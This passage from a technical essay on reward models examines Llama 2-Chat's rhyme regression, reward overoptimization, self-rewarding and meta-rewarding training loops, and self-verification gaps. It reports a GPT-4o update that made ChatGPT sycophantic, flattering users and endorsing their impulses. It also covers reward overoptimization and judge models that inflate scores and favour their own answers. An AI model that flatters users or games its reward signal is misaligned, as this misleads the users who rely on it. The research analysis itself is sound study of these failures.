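Up to version 3, the team trained each version only on samples from the one before. When they read the outputs, they noticed that version 3 struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming lines. For later versions, they added the top-scoring samples from all earlier versions to the training data, and they report that this solved the problem. They give no figures for the regression or the improvement.

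The reward model may have been insensitive to rhyme. Even a small preference for rhyme would rarely change which response was selected if tone or length affected the score more. Alternatively, the model may have forgotten how to rhyme because its training data contained too little rhyme. Touvron and colleagues discuss the problem as forgetting. They also mention that each new version started again from the base model. If so, version 3 was not built on version 2, and the loss probably came from the samples used to train it rather than from parameters drifting over several rounds.

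Adding old samples changed the training data but not how the reward model scored poems. A reward model that scored unrhymed verse higher would also have selected unrhymed verse from the old samples, so the success of the repair is evidence against such a bias. It is weaker evidence that rhyme affected the scores, because samples from earlier versions would contain more rhymes even if they were selected at random.

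Suppose that the reward model scores rhyming and unrhymed poems equally, that 80% of version 1's poems rhyme, and that each round of copying loses a tenth of the rhymes. The share falls to 72% in version 2 and 65% in version 3. Version 4 would drop to 58% if it learned only from version 3, but would stay at 65% if it learned from equal parts of all three, so the old samples would stop the decline without reversing it. A full recovery would suggest that the reward model scored rhyming poems at least somewhat higher, or that something else had changed. Meta was also improving its reward models and collecting more prompts between versions, and either could have helped.

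On balance, the repair suggests that forgetting caused the regression, but both explanations could be true. Copying may have lost some rhymes in each round, and a reward model that scored rhyming poems higher would have helped to restore them. To separate the causes, one could mark which of version 2's poems rhyme and check whether they scored higher than unrhymed answers to the same prompt. One could also retrain version 3, adding the old samples and changing nothing else.

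The overall measurements did not reveal the problem, since poor rhymes would hardly affect average scores. Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety at about version 3, as scored by Meta's own reward models. As a safeguard, the team also scored outputs with a more general reward model trained on public data, and the two sets of scores did not diverge.

### Accuracy on the model's own outputs

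Before each round, Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons of answers from the latest models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the chatbot's outputs change. Continued training against a fixed reward model leads to overoptimization, in which the reward score keeps rising while the quality people perceive rises for a time and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022 by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its labels. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), they found that larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The best-of-ten calculation above suggests one reason. When an answer scores unusually high, part of the score is usually due to the scorer's error, and training makes such answers more common.

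In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) attribute overoptimization to a shift in the data. A reward model learns from the initial model's answers but must then judge answers from a model that training has changed. Because it can't represent human preferences perfectly, the version that fits the old answers best is generally not the one that fits the new answers best. Even unlimited comparisons of old answers would not solve this. They retrain the reward model on the existing comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current model is likely to write. On a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries to 73.6%, from 62.9% with standard training.

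The better reward model explains only part of this gain. The method also changes the reference model, and training penalises departures from that model. In a separate single-run comparison, changing only the reference model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore required no change to the reward model.

Collecting new comparisons is the more direct remedy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested it over four rounds with a gold reward model as the judge. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained under every design. Restarting the generator from its initial fine-tuned state was robust, while generators that continued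 from later states often failed to recover from early overoptimization. This only partly resembles Meta's repair, because Wolf and colleagues pooled old data for the reward model and Meta pooled old samples for the generator. Their generator was also small, with 410 million parameters.

Testing a filter on other models' answers can be misleading. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for the same 2.8-billion-parameter generator. They varied the share of training prompts whose answers came from the generator itself, and took the rest from a public dataset. The table shows three of the five and an artificial reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives all answers similar scores.

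| Reward model | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the generator | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 50% from the generator | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 0% from the generator | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

A developer who compared the first and third reward models on the public dataset would choose the third, which is 13 points better there but 7 points worse on the answers it would have to judge.

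### Reward variance and harmless errors

Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that the generator is likely to give to a prompt:

Var = E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) )² ]

Here r̄(x) is the average score of the generator's answers to prompt x. Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Variance matters for policy-gradient methods, reinforcement learning methods that make an answer more or less likely according to how far its score is from the average. If all likely answers have nearly the same score, each update is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), however accurate the ranking is. In their experiment, the perfectly accurate reward model that gave answers similar scores improved the generator more slowly than less accurate ones. But after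 long enough training with an inaccurate reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall.

This probably doesn't explain the loss of rhyme, because choosing the best of K samples depends only on how their scores rank. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 lead to the same choice as scores of 0, 5 and 10. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-K selection. Variance would have mattered only when Meta added reinforcement learning, which was after the regression.

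In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that policy-gradient training also makes some scoring errors harmless. An incorrect score has little effect if the generator almost never writes the answer, or if the score is still below the average. An error can even help when a mediocre answer is common and the best answer is rare. Giving the mediocre answer the fairly high score it deserves can keep the generator producing it for a long time, and scoring it too low avoids the delay. They prove this for a simplified model and find a similar effect when training a language model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both.

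They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the language models improved. The correlation was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even for a version of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless. A reward model's accuracy in a domain is therefore a weak predictor of how training will affect that domain, though low accuracy is still a useful warning sign.

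### Reward models outside their training domain

Better labels do not necessarily make a reward model reliable on other data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on correct preference labels, then used those models to label training data for larger ones. They tested the larger models on other datasets in the same broad category, helpfulness or harmlessness. One Llama model beat its small teacher by 1.74 points on the dataset it was trained on, by 5.79 on a second helpfulness dataset and by only 0.60 on a third.

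With the standard method, the larger models fell short of the accuracy achievable with correct labels by an average of 1.01 points on their own datasets and 6.37 points on the others. The teachers' labelling errors accounted for only 1.15 of those 6.37 points. The other 5.22 remained when the larger models learned from correct labels, so most of the shortfall came from the difference between datasets. If gaps this large occur within a single category such as helpfulness, high accuracy on ordinary chat is weak evidence of high accuracy on verse.

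Large differences between domains also persist in recent reward models. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared 7-billion-parameter reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. The table shows the percent accuracy of four of them, including the paper's own, on two public tests, RM-Bench and RewardBench.

| Reward model | Safety, RM-Bench | Mathematics, RM-Bench | Code, RM-Bench | Code, RewardBench |
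|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge | 90.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 89.7 |
| RM-R1 (Qwen version) | 91.2 | 63.3 | 52.5 | 89.4 |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek version) | 84.3 | 84.1 | 56.5 | 87.0 |
| RM-OPD (DeepSeek version) | 92.0 | 91.3 | 60.6 | 95.0 |

RM-OPD scores 95.0% on code in one test and 60.6% in the other, so a single accuracy figure for code would mean little unless readers also knew how hard the pairs were. Accuracy in Meta's data likewise depended on whether the pairs were clear-cut or near-ties. RM-OPD reached 65.0% on pairwise comparisons of creative writing, a domain it was not trained on. A conventionally trained reward model reached 67.7% after training on the same mixture of mathematics, code and safety.

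Reward models can themselves regress in one domain while improving in another. When Su and colleagues trained one on mathematics, its accuracy on safety fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding code and safety data raised its safety accuracy to 82.2% but lowered its mathematics accuracy from 96.4% to 92.6%. They reduced this interference by training a specialist for each domain and teaching a single model to imitate all of them. Meta avoided part of this problem by using two separate reward models.

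### An added reward signal in ChatGPT

Combining several reward signals can also weaken one that was limiting a behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

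In an invented example, the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while user ratings score it 0.5 points above. With equal weights, the candid answer wins by 0.5 points. If user ratings have three times the weight of the main signal, the flattering answer wins by 0.5 points.

The comparison with Llama 2-Chat is limited because OpenAI's explanation does not isolate the effect of the new reward. OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment and says that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed. In both cases, though, overall scores looked good, and people who used the model noticed something that the scores did not show. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users in a small trial had seemed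 to like it.

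## A model that judges its own answers in Self-Rewarding Language Models

Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons to train its reward models, and had to collect more whenever the chatbot changed. A model that grades its own answers needs far fewer, and its grading might improve as its answers do. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) tested this idea on Llama 2 70B, the base model behind Llama 2-Chat. Two rounds of training on its own judgments made the model much better at conversation, but its scores on seven of nine other tests fell in both rounds.

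### One model as generator and filter

Before the loop began, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on two small datasets from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. They used 3,200 highly ranked answers to teach the model to follow instructions, and 1,630 examples of grading to teach it to judge answers. To make the grading examples, they had a model trained only on the first dataset write justifications and scores for ranked answers, then kept the ones whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They call the model trained on both datasets M1.

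In each round of the loop, Llama 2-Chat wrote new prompts in the style of Open Assistant, and the current model wrote four answers to each. The same model then graded every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal. The first round used 3,964 pairs and produced M2, and the second used 6,942 pairs and produced M3. The researchers used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop each training run.

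The judging prompt awards up to five points, which add up. An answer earns a point for each of the following:

- giving some relevant information
- addressing a substantial part of the question
- answering its basic elements in a useful way
- being well organised, comprehensive and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective
- being perfectly tailored to the question and showing expert knowledge

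None of these criteria covers correctness. A wrong solution to a math problem can be relevant, complete and clear, so it could score four or five.

The judge's agreement with people depended on how the prompt described the scale. Before any training in judging, its ranking of two answers matched the human ranking 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt, but only 26.6% with a prompt that described each of the five grades separately. Agreement probably fell so far below 50% because of ties, since two equal scores can't match a human ranking. A loop that skipped the grading examples also produced many ties. Most answers scored 4, so only 541 usable pairs remained in the first round, and the model improved much less.

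Yuan and colleagues also tried training without rejected answers. They added 11,254 of the model's own answers, all with perfect scores, to the supervised training data, but performance did not improve. The judge's rankings were therefore useful for making pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but its perfect scores did not reliably identify answers worth training on.

### Better conversation and lower test scores

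The table compares the base model, a version fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers, and the three models with judge training. AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The remaining figures are percentages, and the last row shows how often the judge agreed with people about which of two answers was better.

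| Test | Base model | 3,200 answers only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | | | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| MT-Bench, writing and knowledge | | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.4 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.2 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
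| Natural Questions | 25.3 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| MMLU | 68.9 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| Judge's agreement with people | | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

The gains in conversation are unlikely to be an artefact of using GPT-4 as the evaluator, because the researchers also preferred later models to the version without judge training, by growing margins, in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. On MT-Bench, the loop closed 38% of the gap to a perfect score in writing and knowledge, but only 6% in mathematics, code and reasoning. On reasoning alone, M3 scored 4.80, below the 5.30 of the version trained only on the 3,200 answers. The drop happened before the loop began, when M1 scored 4.35, and the loop then recovered part of it. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so these differences may be noise.

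Yuan and colleagues describe the results on the other tests as roughly unchanged. That is fair for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but less so for ARC-Easy, a school science test on which M3 scored 5.8 points below M1 and 7.9 below the base model. The drop on GSM8K was 34 of 1,319 problems, which could be noise on its own, and M3 still beat the base model there. But scores on seven tests fell in both rounds, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

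Some of this decline may reflect a change in style. For ARC and several other tests, the researchers took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, rather than having it write an answer. Training on long, conversational answers could distort those probabilities. Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accepts only an exact match with a short reference answer, so extra words can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The flat MMLU score is some evidence that the model still had the knowledge. Checking whether M3's rejected answers on Natural Questions contain the correct one would help settle this.

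These losses barely show in the averages. Only 52 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts cover mathematics and logical reasoning, so a 10-point fall on those prompts would lower the overall win rate by about 0.6 points.

### Why mathematics barely improved

Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains in mathematics, code and reasoning to the Open Assistant seed prompts, which contain little reasoning. Another possible reason is that the model could not judge its own answers in mathematics. If so, more mathematics prompts would not have helped.

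The judge's 81.7% agreement with people isn't enough to choose between these explanations. The researchers measured it on general conversation, using answers written by people, and did not break it down by domain. In the loop, the judge had to rank four answers from its own model. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on other sources' answers can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the generator's own.

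Suppose the judge can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, and 60% of the model's solutions are correct, as on GSM8K. For any pair of solutions, there is then a 24% chance that the judge prefers a right solution to a wrong one, a 24% chance of the reverse, and a 52% chance that both are right or both are wrong. Training on this judge's preferences would teach the model nothing about correctness, but would still teach it whatever style the judge rewards. The small changes in mathematics are consistent with this, but also with a loop that had hardly any mathematics prompts.

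*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from a later experiment. The researchers ran the original method on mathematics problems, using the same prompt to score whole solutions. They gave two specialised models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, supervised training and then three rounds of DPO, using 400, 800 and 1,200 problems. They also ran a version that judged individual steps. The table gives average accuracy before and after the three rounds. The last column leaves out two competitions with only 30 and 40 problems, where a few lucky answers can move the average by several points.

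| Model | What the judge graded | All six tests | Four larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Whole solutions | 51.9 → 53.1 | 64.1 → 65.0 |
| 7B | Single steps | 51.3 → 55.7 | 64.0 → 66.5 |
| 72B | Whole solutions | 57.1 → 55.8 | 69.6 → 69.8 |
| 72B | Single steps | 55.9 → 60.6 | 69.3 → 70.6 |

With whole-solution judging, accuracy on the larger tests rose by less than a point, even though every prompt was a mathematics problem. The models had some room to improve, because stepwise judging led to larger gains from the same number of problems. This is evidence against the seed prompts being the full explanation, but it is not conclusive for Llama 2 70B, which was weaker at mathematics than the Qwen models and might have gained more from training on mathematics problems.

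One could test the judge without any training by having M1 write four solutions to each of several hundred GSM8K problems and grade them as in the loop. The problems that matter are those where, according to an answer key, exactly one of the best-scored and worst-scored solutions is correct. If the best-scored solution is the correct one in about half of these problems, the judge is useless for mathematics, but if it is correct in 80%, the shortage of prompts becomes the more likely explanation. A second test would add the same mathematics prompts to two copies of the loop, one with self-judging and one with the answer key. If accuracy rose only with the key, the judge was the problem. If it rose about equally in both, the original loop had mainly lacked prompts.

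### Judging one step at a time

In the stepwise method, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution, compares them in pairs, and scores each by the number of comparisons it wins. The best candidate becomes part of the solution, and the best and worst form a training pair. If all candidates tie, the procedure discards the previous step and tries again. DPO then works as before, except that each pair consists of two possible next steps after the same partial solution.

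Zhang and colleagues chose this design because whole solutions are hard to score. When they tested GPT-4o, its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it chose between two steps. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of choosing between steps, because two judges are more likely to agree by chance on two options than on several possible scores. But GPT-4o was also less consistent with itself when scoring whole solutions (0.72, compared with 0.84).

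The paper reports an upward trend in both mathematics and judging. Its figures support this for mathematics, but almost all of the improvement in judging came from the supervised training before the loop. That training raised the 7B model's accuracy at comparing steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and accuracy was then 91.6%, 92.0% and 92.2% in the next three rounds. For the 72B model, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 95.6% and then stayed within half a point of that.

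Much of the supervision came from outside the model. The researchers trained a separate checker on a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, used it to pair better steps with worse ones, and had OpenAI's o1 write a judgment of each pair. They kept about 4,700 pairs on which o1 agreed with the checker whichever step was shown first. The 500 test pairs came from the same set, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with these two models rather than with human mathematicians. The version that judged whole solutions used different judging examples, so the better results can't be credited to stepwise judging alone.

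The judge's preferences also changed how the model wrote. On MATH, the 72B model's solutions went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length. Multiplying these averages suggests that solutions grew by only about 4%. If the judge favours longer steps, the model can produce them by merging steps, which does less harm than padding. All six tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the models got worse at anything else.

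### Training the judge

M3's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,552 characters, compared with 1,092 for M1's. Judges tend to favour long answers, and a self-judging loop can amplify this preference. Each round selects longer answers, the model learns to write them, and the next round selects the longest of those. GPT-4, the AlpacaEval judge, also tends to favour longer answers, so part of the rise in win rate may come from length rather than quality. Later versions of the test therefore also report a length-controlled win rate.

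*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop with remedies for both length and weak judging. It starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller and newer model. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. To make pairs, the loop treats answers with nearly the same score as equally good, then uses the shortest of the best as the preferred answer and the longest of the worst as the rejected one. If scores ranged from 3 to 5, the final setting of 0.4 would put answers scoring at least 4.2 in the top group and those scoring at most 3.8 in the bottom group. This rule kept the average length almost constant, at 1,943 characters before the loop and 2,003 after it.

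To train the judge, the researchers gave the model a third task, which was to pick the more accurate of two of its own judgments of the same answer. They chose the answers whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about them. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected judgments, as they did with the answers. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4%. The same loop with length control but no judge training reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on training the judge. Performance in mathematics improved only slightly.

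It is also unclear how much the judge itself improved. Its agreement with human rankings from Open Assistant was 63.2% before the loop, 57.7% after the first round, 66.6% after the second and 63.0% at the end. The researchers suspect that the judge had adapted to its own model's answers, which differ from those that people write. They also had the judge pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original model. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the judge's order 73.5% of the time before the loop and 79.3% afterwards. Without judge training, the final figure was almost the same, at 78.4%.

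GPT-4's agreement was much lower on 170 ordinary pairs of answers from the original model, at 51.5% before the loop, which is close to chance, and 57.4% after it, with ties counted as half. Best–worst pairs work partly because even a weak judge can be right fairly often about the extremes of a larger set, and only the extremes enter the training data.

Training the judge on its own verdicts also created new biases. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions called for whole numbers. It also increasingly preferred whichever judgment came first. The researchers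 trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and report that this position bias hindered further improvement in the third.

These biases arose because nothing outside the model checked whether the preferred judgment was right, whereas the grading examples in the original loop had to match a human ranking. Outside checks can also fail. With Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, in place of the self-judge, the first round reached only 24.6% instead of 27.9%, perhaps because this reward model favoured long answers.

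### Using DPO's own reward

A model trained with DPO can score answers without a judging prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use the quantity that DPO compares within each pair:

r(x, y) = β · log( πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x) )

This implicit reward is high when training has made answer y more likely than it was under the reference model. The score is continuous, so ties are rare, and the model doesn't need to write a judgment to calculate it. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on a larger dataset of 555,000 comparisons.

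The raw reward strongly favoured length. In the first round, the preferred answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty α·|y|, where |y| is the answer's length in characters, and chose α so that preferred and rejected answers had nearly the same average length. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, one round without the penalty raised the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.7% to 15.4%, but the length-controlled rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. With the penalty, the length-controlled rate reached 18.9%. Doubling the penalty lowered it to 14.4%, with answers averaging only 876 characters. Yuan and colleagues used no such correction, so their win rates probably overstate the gain in quality by an unknown amount.

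Chen and colleagues also mixed some of the original preference data into each round to limit forgetting. Llama 2-Chat's developers had reused old samples for the same reason. The best share of original data was half for Zephyr and a tenth for a Llama-3 model. The table gives length-controlled win rates for their method and for a loop in which the model graded its own answers with the five-point prompt.

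| Starting model | Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Implicit reward | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| | Five-point prompt | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | Implicit reward | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| | Five-point prompt | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The third round wiped out most of the gains from the implicit reward. The formula may be one reason. From the second round on, πθ is the current model and πref is the one before it, so the reward favours whatever the last round made more likely. If that round reinforced a mistake, the next one tends to reinforce it further. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3 also declined with the five-point prompt, which doesn't use the formula.

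The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed. The results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct are consistent with this. Those runs sampled prompts from a pool of 20,000, and length-controlled win rates rose in all four rounds, with or without judge training. But the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, including the starting model and the number of judgments. Chen and colleagues tested only conversation and technical questions and did not report results by domain, so readers can't tell from the overall scores which skills declined.

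### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A model that grades its own answers might score them too high. In the loops described here, adding half a point to each of its answers would do no harm, because all the candidates come from the same model and the best and worst would stay the same. The same increase would matter in a loop that keeps every answer above a fixed score, or one that mixes answers from several models. Even in a self-judging loop, a preference for the model's most typical answers would affect the ranking.

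*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no general tendency for models to favour their own answers. It tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval prompts, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find pairs of answers with nearly equal quality. It counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a designated answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

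Skill at judging did not prevent this bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers, even though it picked the better answer in 87% of clear-cut pairs, more than any other model tested. Asking judges to compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. The prompts had no separate mathematics category. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, checked frontier models as graders in June 2026 and found no strong tendency to favour a grader's own model family.

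Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies often mistook poor judgment for self-preference. A judge that has answered a question wrongly may be unable to recognise a better answer, even when the worse answer isn't its own. To test this, they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On AlpacaEval prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The difference was 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B, so some models do show real self-preference.

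When a model judges its own answers in mathematics, failing to recognise a better answer is a more serious problem than self-preference. Correcting for self-preference would not help a judge that can't solve the problem or tell which solution is right. A different judge with the same weakness would not help either, although Lu and colleagues' results suggest that an unrelated model would at least be less likely to accept the generator's particular mistakes.

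## Which tasks a model can verify better than it can perform

The self-rewarding experiments don't clearly show in which domains a model can pick out its own correct answers, because their scores were measured after training and also reflect forgetting and changes of style. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues measured the filtering step on its own. Filtering raised scores by a few points in grade-school mathematics and hardly at all on trivia questions. On small sudoku puzzles, it helped only a few of the largest models.

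### The gap and the relative gap

Write J(f) for the accuracy of a generator f in one domain, and f[g] for the mix of answers that remains after a filter g has made its selection. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

When a model filters its own answers, f and g are the same model.

A generator that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap above one point, however good the filter is. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible there and then averages over the prompts:

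relative gap(f, g) = E[ (A′(x) − A(x)) / (1 − A(x)) ]

Here A(x) is the share of correct answers to prompt x before filtering, and A′(x) is the share afterwards.

In the invented two-domain example from the first section, the gap is 85.7 − 40 = +45.7 points in mathematics and 67.5 − 70 = −2.5 points on factual questions. If all prompts in a domain are equally hard, the relative gap is 0.457/0.60 = 76% in mathematics and −0.025/0.30 = −8% on factual questions.

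When prompts differ in difficulty, the gap and the relative gap can have opposite signs. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 on a hard prompt and lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85 on an easy one. Average accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but the changes relative to each prompt's initial error rate are +20% and −50%, which average −15%. The signs also differed for Qwen-1.5 7B on GSM8K, where one filter setting produced a gap of 0.70 points and a relative gap of −0.35%.

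With ft for the model in round t and ε for the copying error in training, the lower bound on what a round gains is

J(ft+1) − J(ft) ≥ gap(ft, g) − ε

If ε is 3 points, the mathematics score in the example must rise by at least 42.7 points. For factual questions, the bound only rules out a loss of more than 5.5 points. The actual gain can also exceed the gap, as it did for two Qwen models in the first round because they had learned to state answers in the required format. A higher score after training is therefore weaker evidence of a good filter than the gap is.

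### Three ways to get a verdict

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each prompt and had a model judge each answer once. They used several families of Qwen, Llama and Yi models, all of them base models without instruction training, because developers sometimes build self-improvement into the chat versions. They compared three kinds of verdict:

- Multiple choice: the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" without explanation. The score is the probability of "Correct" divided by the combined probability of the two labels.
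- Reasoned score: the model writes a short justification and then a grade from 1 to 10. In a variant, it ends with a yes or no.
- Tournament: the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance. Five rounds reduce 32 answers to one.

The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K. The multiple-choice filter kept the top fifth of answers to each question, and the reasoned-score filter kept those graded 8 or higher. Gaps are in percentage points, and relative gaps are in percent.

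| Model size | Accuracy | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, tournament | Gap, reasoned score | Relative gap, reasoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.42 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 2.70 | −0.44 | 0.95 | 3.10 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 4.63 | 2.08 | 2.14 | 6.92 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 7.42 | 3.59 | 1.84 | 5.50 |
| 14B | 63.9 | −5.61 | 3.16 | 1.69 | 8.00 |
| 32B | 70.3 | −1.98 | −1.03 | 1.84 | 8.40 |
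| 72B | 74.6 | 4.75 | 6.40 | 2.47 | 14.96 |

Multiple choice produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. A developer who tested it on the 7B model and then used it with the 14B model would have trained on answers worse than unfiltered ones. The reasoned score was steadier but never added more than 2.5 points in this family.

Combining the methods can help because they often disagree. Keeping only the answers that passed multiple choice and both kinds of reasoned verdict gave the 7B model a gap of 9.12 points. But the same combination gave the 14B model a gap of −5.60 points, so the better filters did not offset the bad one.

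Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, and report gaps of zero or less for nearly all methods with Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. With multiple-choice verification, keeping the top fifth of answers gave Qwen-2 0.5B a gap of 3.39 points and Llama-2 7B a gap of 2.20. But with reasoned verdicts, all three models had gaps below one point.

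### Larger models, stronger generators and later rounds

The relative gap grows with pretraining compute, at least for some kinds of verdict. With the reasoned score, it rose in 14 of the 15 steps from one model to the next larger one in the same family, with the exception of the step from 4B to 7B. The plain gap shows no such trend.

This does not prove that larger models are better judges. For a filter with fixed true-positive and false-positive rates, the relative gap on a prompt with accuracy p is

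p·(TPR − FPR) / ( p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR )

If TPR exceeds FPR, the relative gap rises with p. For a filter with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4, it is 9% when p is 0.1, 33% when p is 0.5 and 47% when p is 0.9. Larger models answer more questions correctly, so their relative gaps would grow even if they were no better at judging answers.

Better evidence comes from tests in which one model judged another's answers, using the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with the size of the judge when the generator was fixed, so larger models were better judges, but it shrank as the generator improved when the judge was fixed. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models' mistakes being harder to detect. Part of it is arithmetic, though. If a judge always accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the gap still falls from 16.7 points to 4.7 as the generator's accuracy rises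 from 50% to 90%. The gap was not guaranteed to be positive when a small model judged a much larger one.

The gap also shrinks when a model trains on its own verdicts. Song and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B. With reasoned yes-or-no verdicts, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. With multiple-choice verdicts, it disappeared after one round. A model with a gap of zero can still make mistakes, but it accepts them about as readily as its correct answers.

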